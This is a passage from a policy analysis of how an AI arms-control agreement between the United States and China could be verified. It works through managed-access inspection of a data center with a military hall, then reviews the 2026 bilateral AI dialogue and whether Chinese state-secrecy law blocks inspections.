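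Taking samples is also riskier for AI models than for chemicals. An inspector can identify the chemicals in a reactor from a few milliliters but still can't make them on an industrial scale. A single model checkpoint may contain nearly everything the developer spent months and hundreds of millions of yuan to produce.

Chemical evidence also lasts longer than training logs. Traces of a nerve agent can survive a cleanup, so the convention can allow the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to admit them to a challenged site. An operator could delete a training log in seconds, so an AI agreement would need either commitments to the records before any inspection or a much shorter delay.

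Logging off the computers would also prevent inspectors from examining them, which is the purpose of the inspection. Managed access still works for counting chips and checking cables, but for weights and logs, inspectors have to combine it with the technical checks described earlier.

### Managed access at a data center with a military hall

Consider the earlier mixed-use site, with 10,000 chips in civilian halls and 2,000 in a military hall. The agreement caps each training run at 10^25 FLOP. The host might offer the following:

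| Area | What the host covers | What inspectors count or see | Alternative evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian halls | Screens and customers' names | All 10,000 chips and the logs of their use | None needed if the logs pass |
| Military hall | Screens, labels and the work on the servers | The number of covered servers, and the outside of some of them | A Chinese-run check of the sealed log |
| Network | The content of traffic | Every cable that enters or leaves the military hall | Proof that no cable links it to the civilian halls |
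| Electricity | Detailed readings over time | The capacity of the hall's power supply | A sealed meter that gives a monthly total |

With eight chips per server, the military hall holds 250 servers. Inspectors could pick 25 at random and ask the host to uncover their casings, which show the equipment's model but not what it computes. If 25 of the 250 servers contained faster chips than the host had declared, inspectors would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one, provided the casings were genuine.

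If the army refuses to confirm even the number of servers, inspectors could use the power supply to calculate the maximum number of chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 2.6 megawatts, excluding power for cooling, supports about 2,000 chips. Inspectors would also need to know the chip generation, since newer chips do more computation with the same power.

None of this shows what the hall computed, so the host has to offer something more. It could run the sealed log through a device that both sides had checked beforehand and that answers only yes or no, or it could keep the hall small. At the chip speed assumed earlier for this site, a hall with fewer than about 790 chips could not perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. The agreement might therefore let the army keep halls below that size closed, as long as they had no outside connections that would let the operator link several of them for one large run.

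If the host refused every alternative, the inspectors should report the question as unresolved, because a closed door alone doesn't prove a violation.

### China's position in the 2026 talks

China has agreed to talk with the United States about AI risks but has not publicly accepted inspections. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

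Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account, described the agenda planned for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. The negotiators wanted to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. Yuyuan Tantian added that there should be consequences for failing to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side's agenda included access to weights, logs or data centers.

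Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account doesn't include that agreement, and neither account describes a way to verify it. No public record of a separate November dialogue seems to have appeared by early December.

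The foreign ministry's statements are mixed on whether China would accept international inspections. On September 14, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, a spokesperson warned that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later the same spokesperson called for prompt safeguards to stop AI getting out of control and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing it (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). This suggests that China would prefer an international inspectorate to an American one. In August, when objecting to American pressure on other countries' choice of AI partners, the ministry had asked others to respect every country's "digital sovereignty" (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based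 confrontation on AI*, 2026). China could use the same phrase to argue against intrusive inspections.

American reluctance is also an obstacle. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on November 24 that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Inspections would make sense only after the two countries had agreed on those duties.

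The incident channel could be the first test of disclosure. If someone stole a classified Chinese model, the implementing regulation would require the body concerned to report the leak to the secrecy authorities within 24 hours, but it sets no procedure for warning the United States. China would have to decide which agency could send the warning and how much it could reveal about the model. It would face the same questions on a larger scale under an AI inspectorate.

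### Is secrecy law a barrier or a bargaining position?

The barrier is real for a company or junior official, who can't waive the state's interest, may be unable to read the catalogue that applies, and faces punishment for misjudging what it covers. A treaty that promised only "cooperation" would give them good reason to refuse. China has also never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, even though greater openness might have eased foreign suspicion, which suggests that its secrecy is more than a negotiating tactic.

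The top leaders who would approve an AI treaty also control the secrecy system, because Article 3 of the State Secrets Law puts secrecy work under the Communist Party, whose central secrecy body sets the main policies. The ministries that maintain the data and export rules answer to the same leaders. China has made exceptions before when it wanted an agreement. It did so for chemical inspectors, and in 2022 it let American regulators inspect the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in the United States.

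The second view is more convincing as an account of what China could do. If Chinese negotiators said that the law forbade an inspection, the other side could reasonably ask which provision they meant and which authority could change it. But not every refusal would be a bluff, because leaders who can disclose the location of the country's largest computing sites may still decide that an AI agreement isn't worth the military risk.

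Domestic preparation would be better evidence of China's intentions than statements about openness. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, China had already told its companies what to report and to whom. To admit AI inspectors, China would similarly have to name a national authority, exempt the inspectors from the export ban and protect the staff who answered their questions. It has not announced any of these steps.
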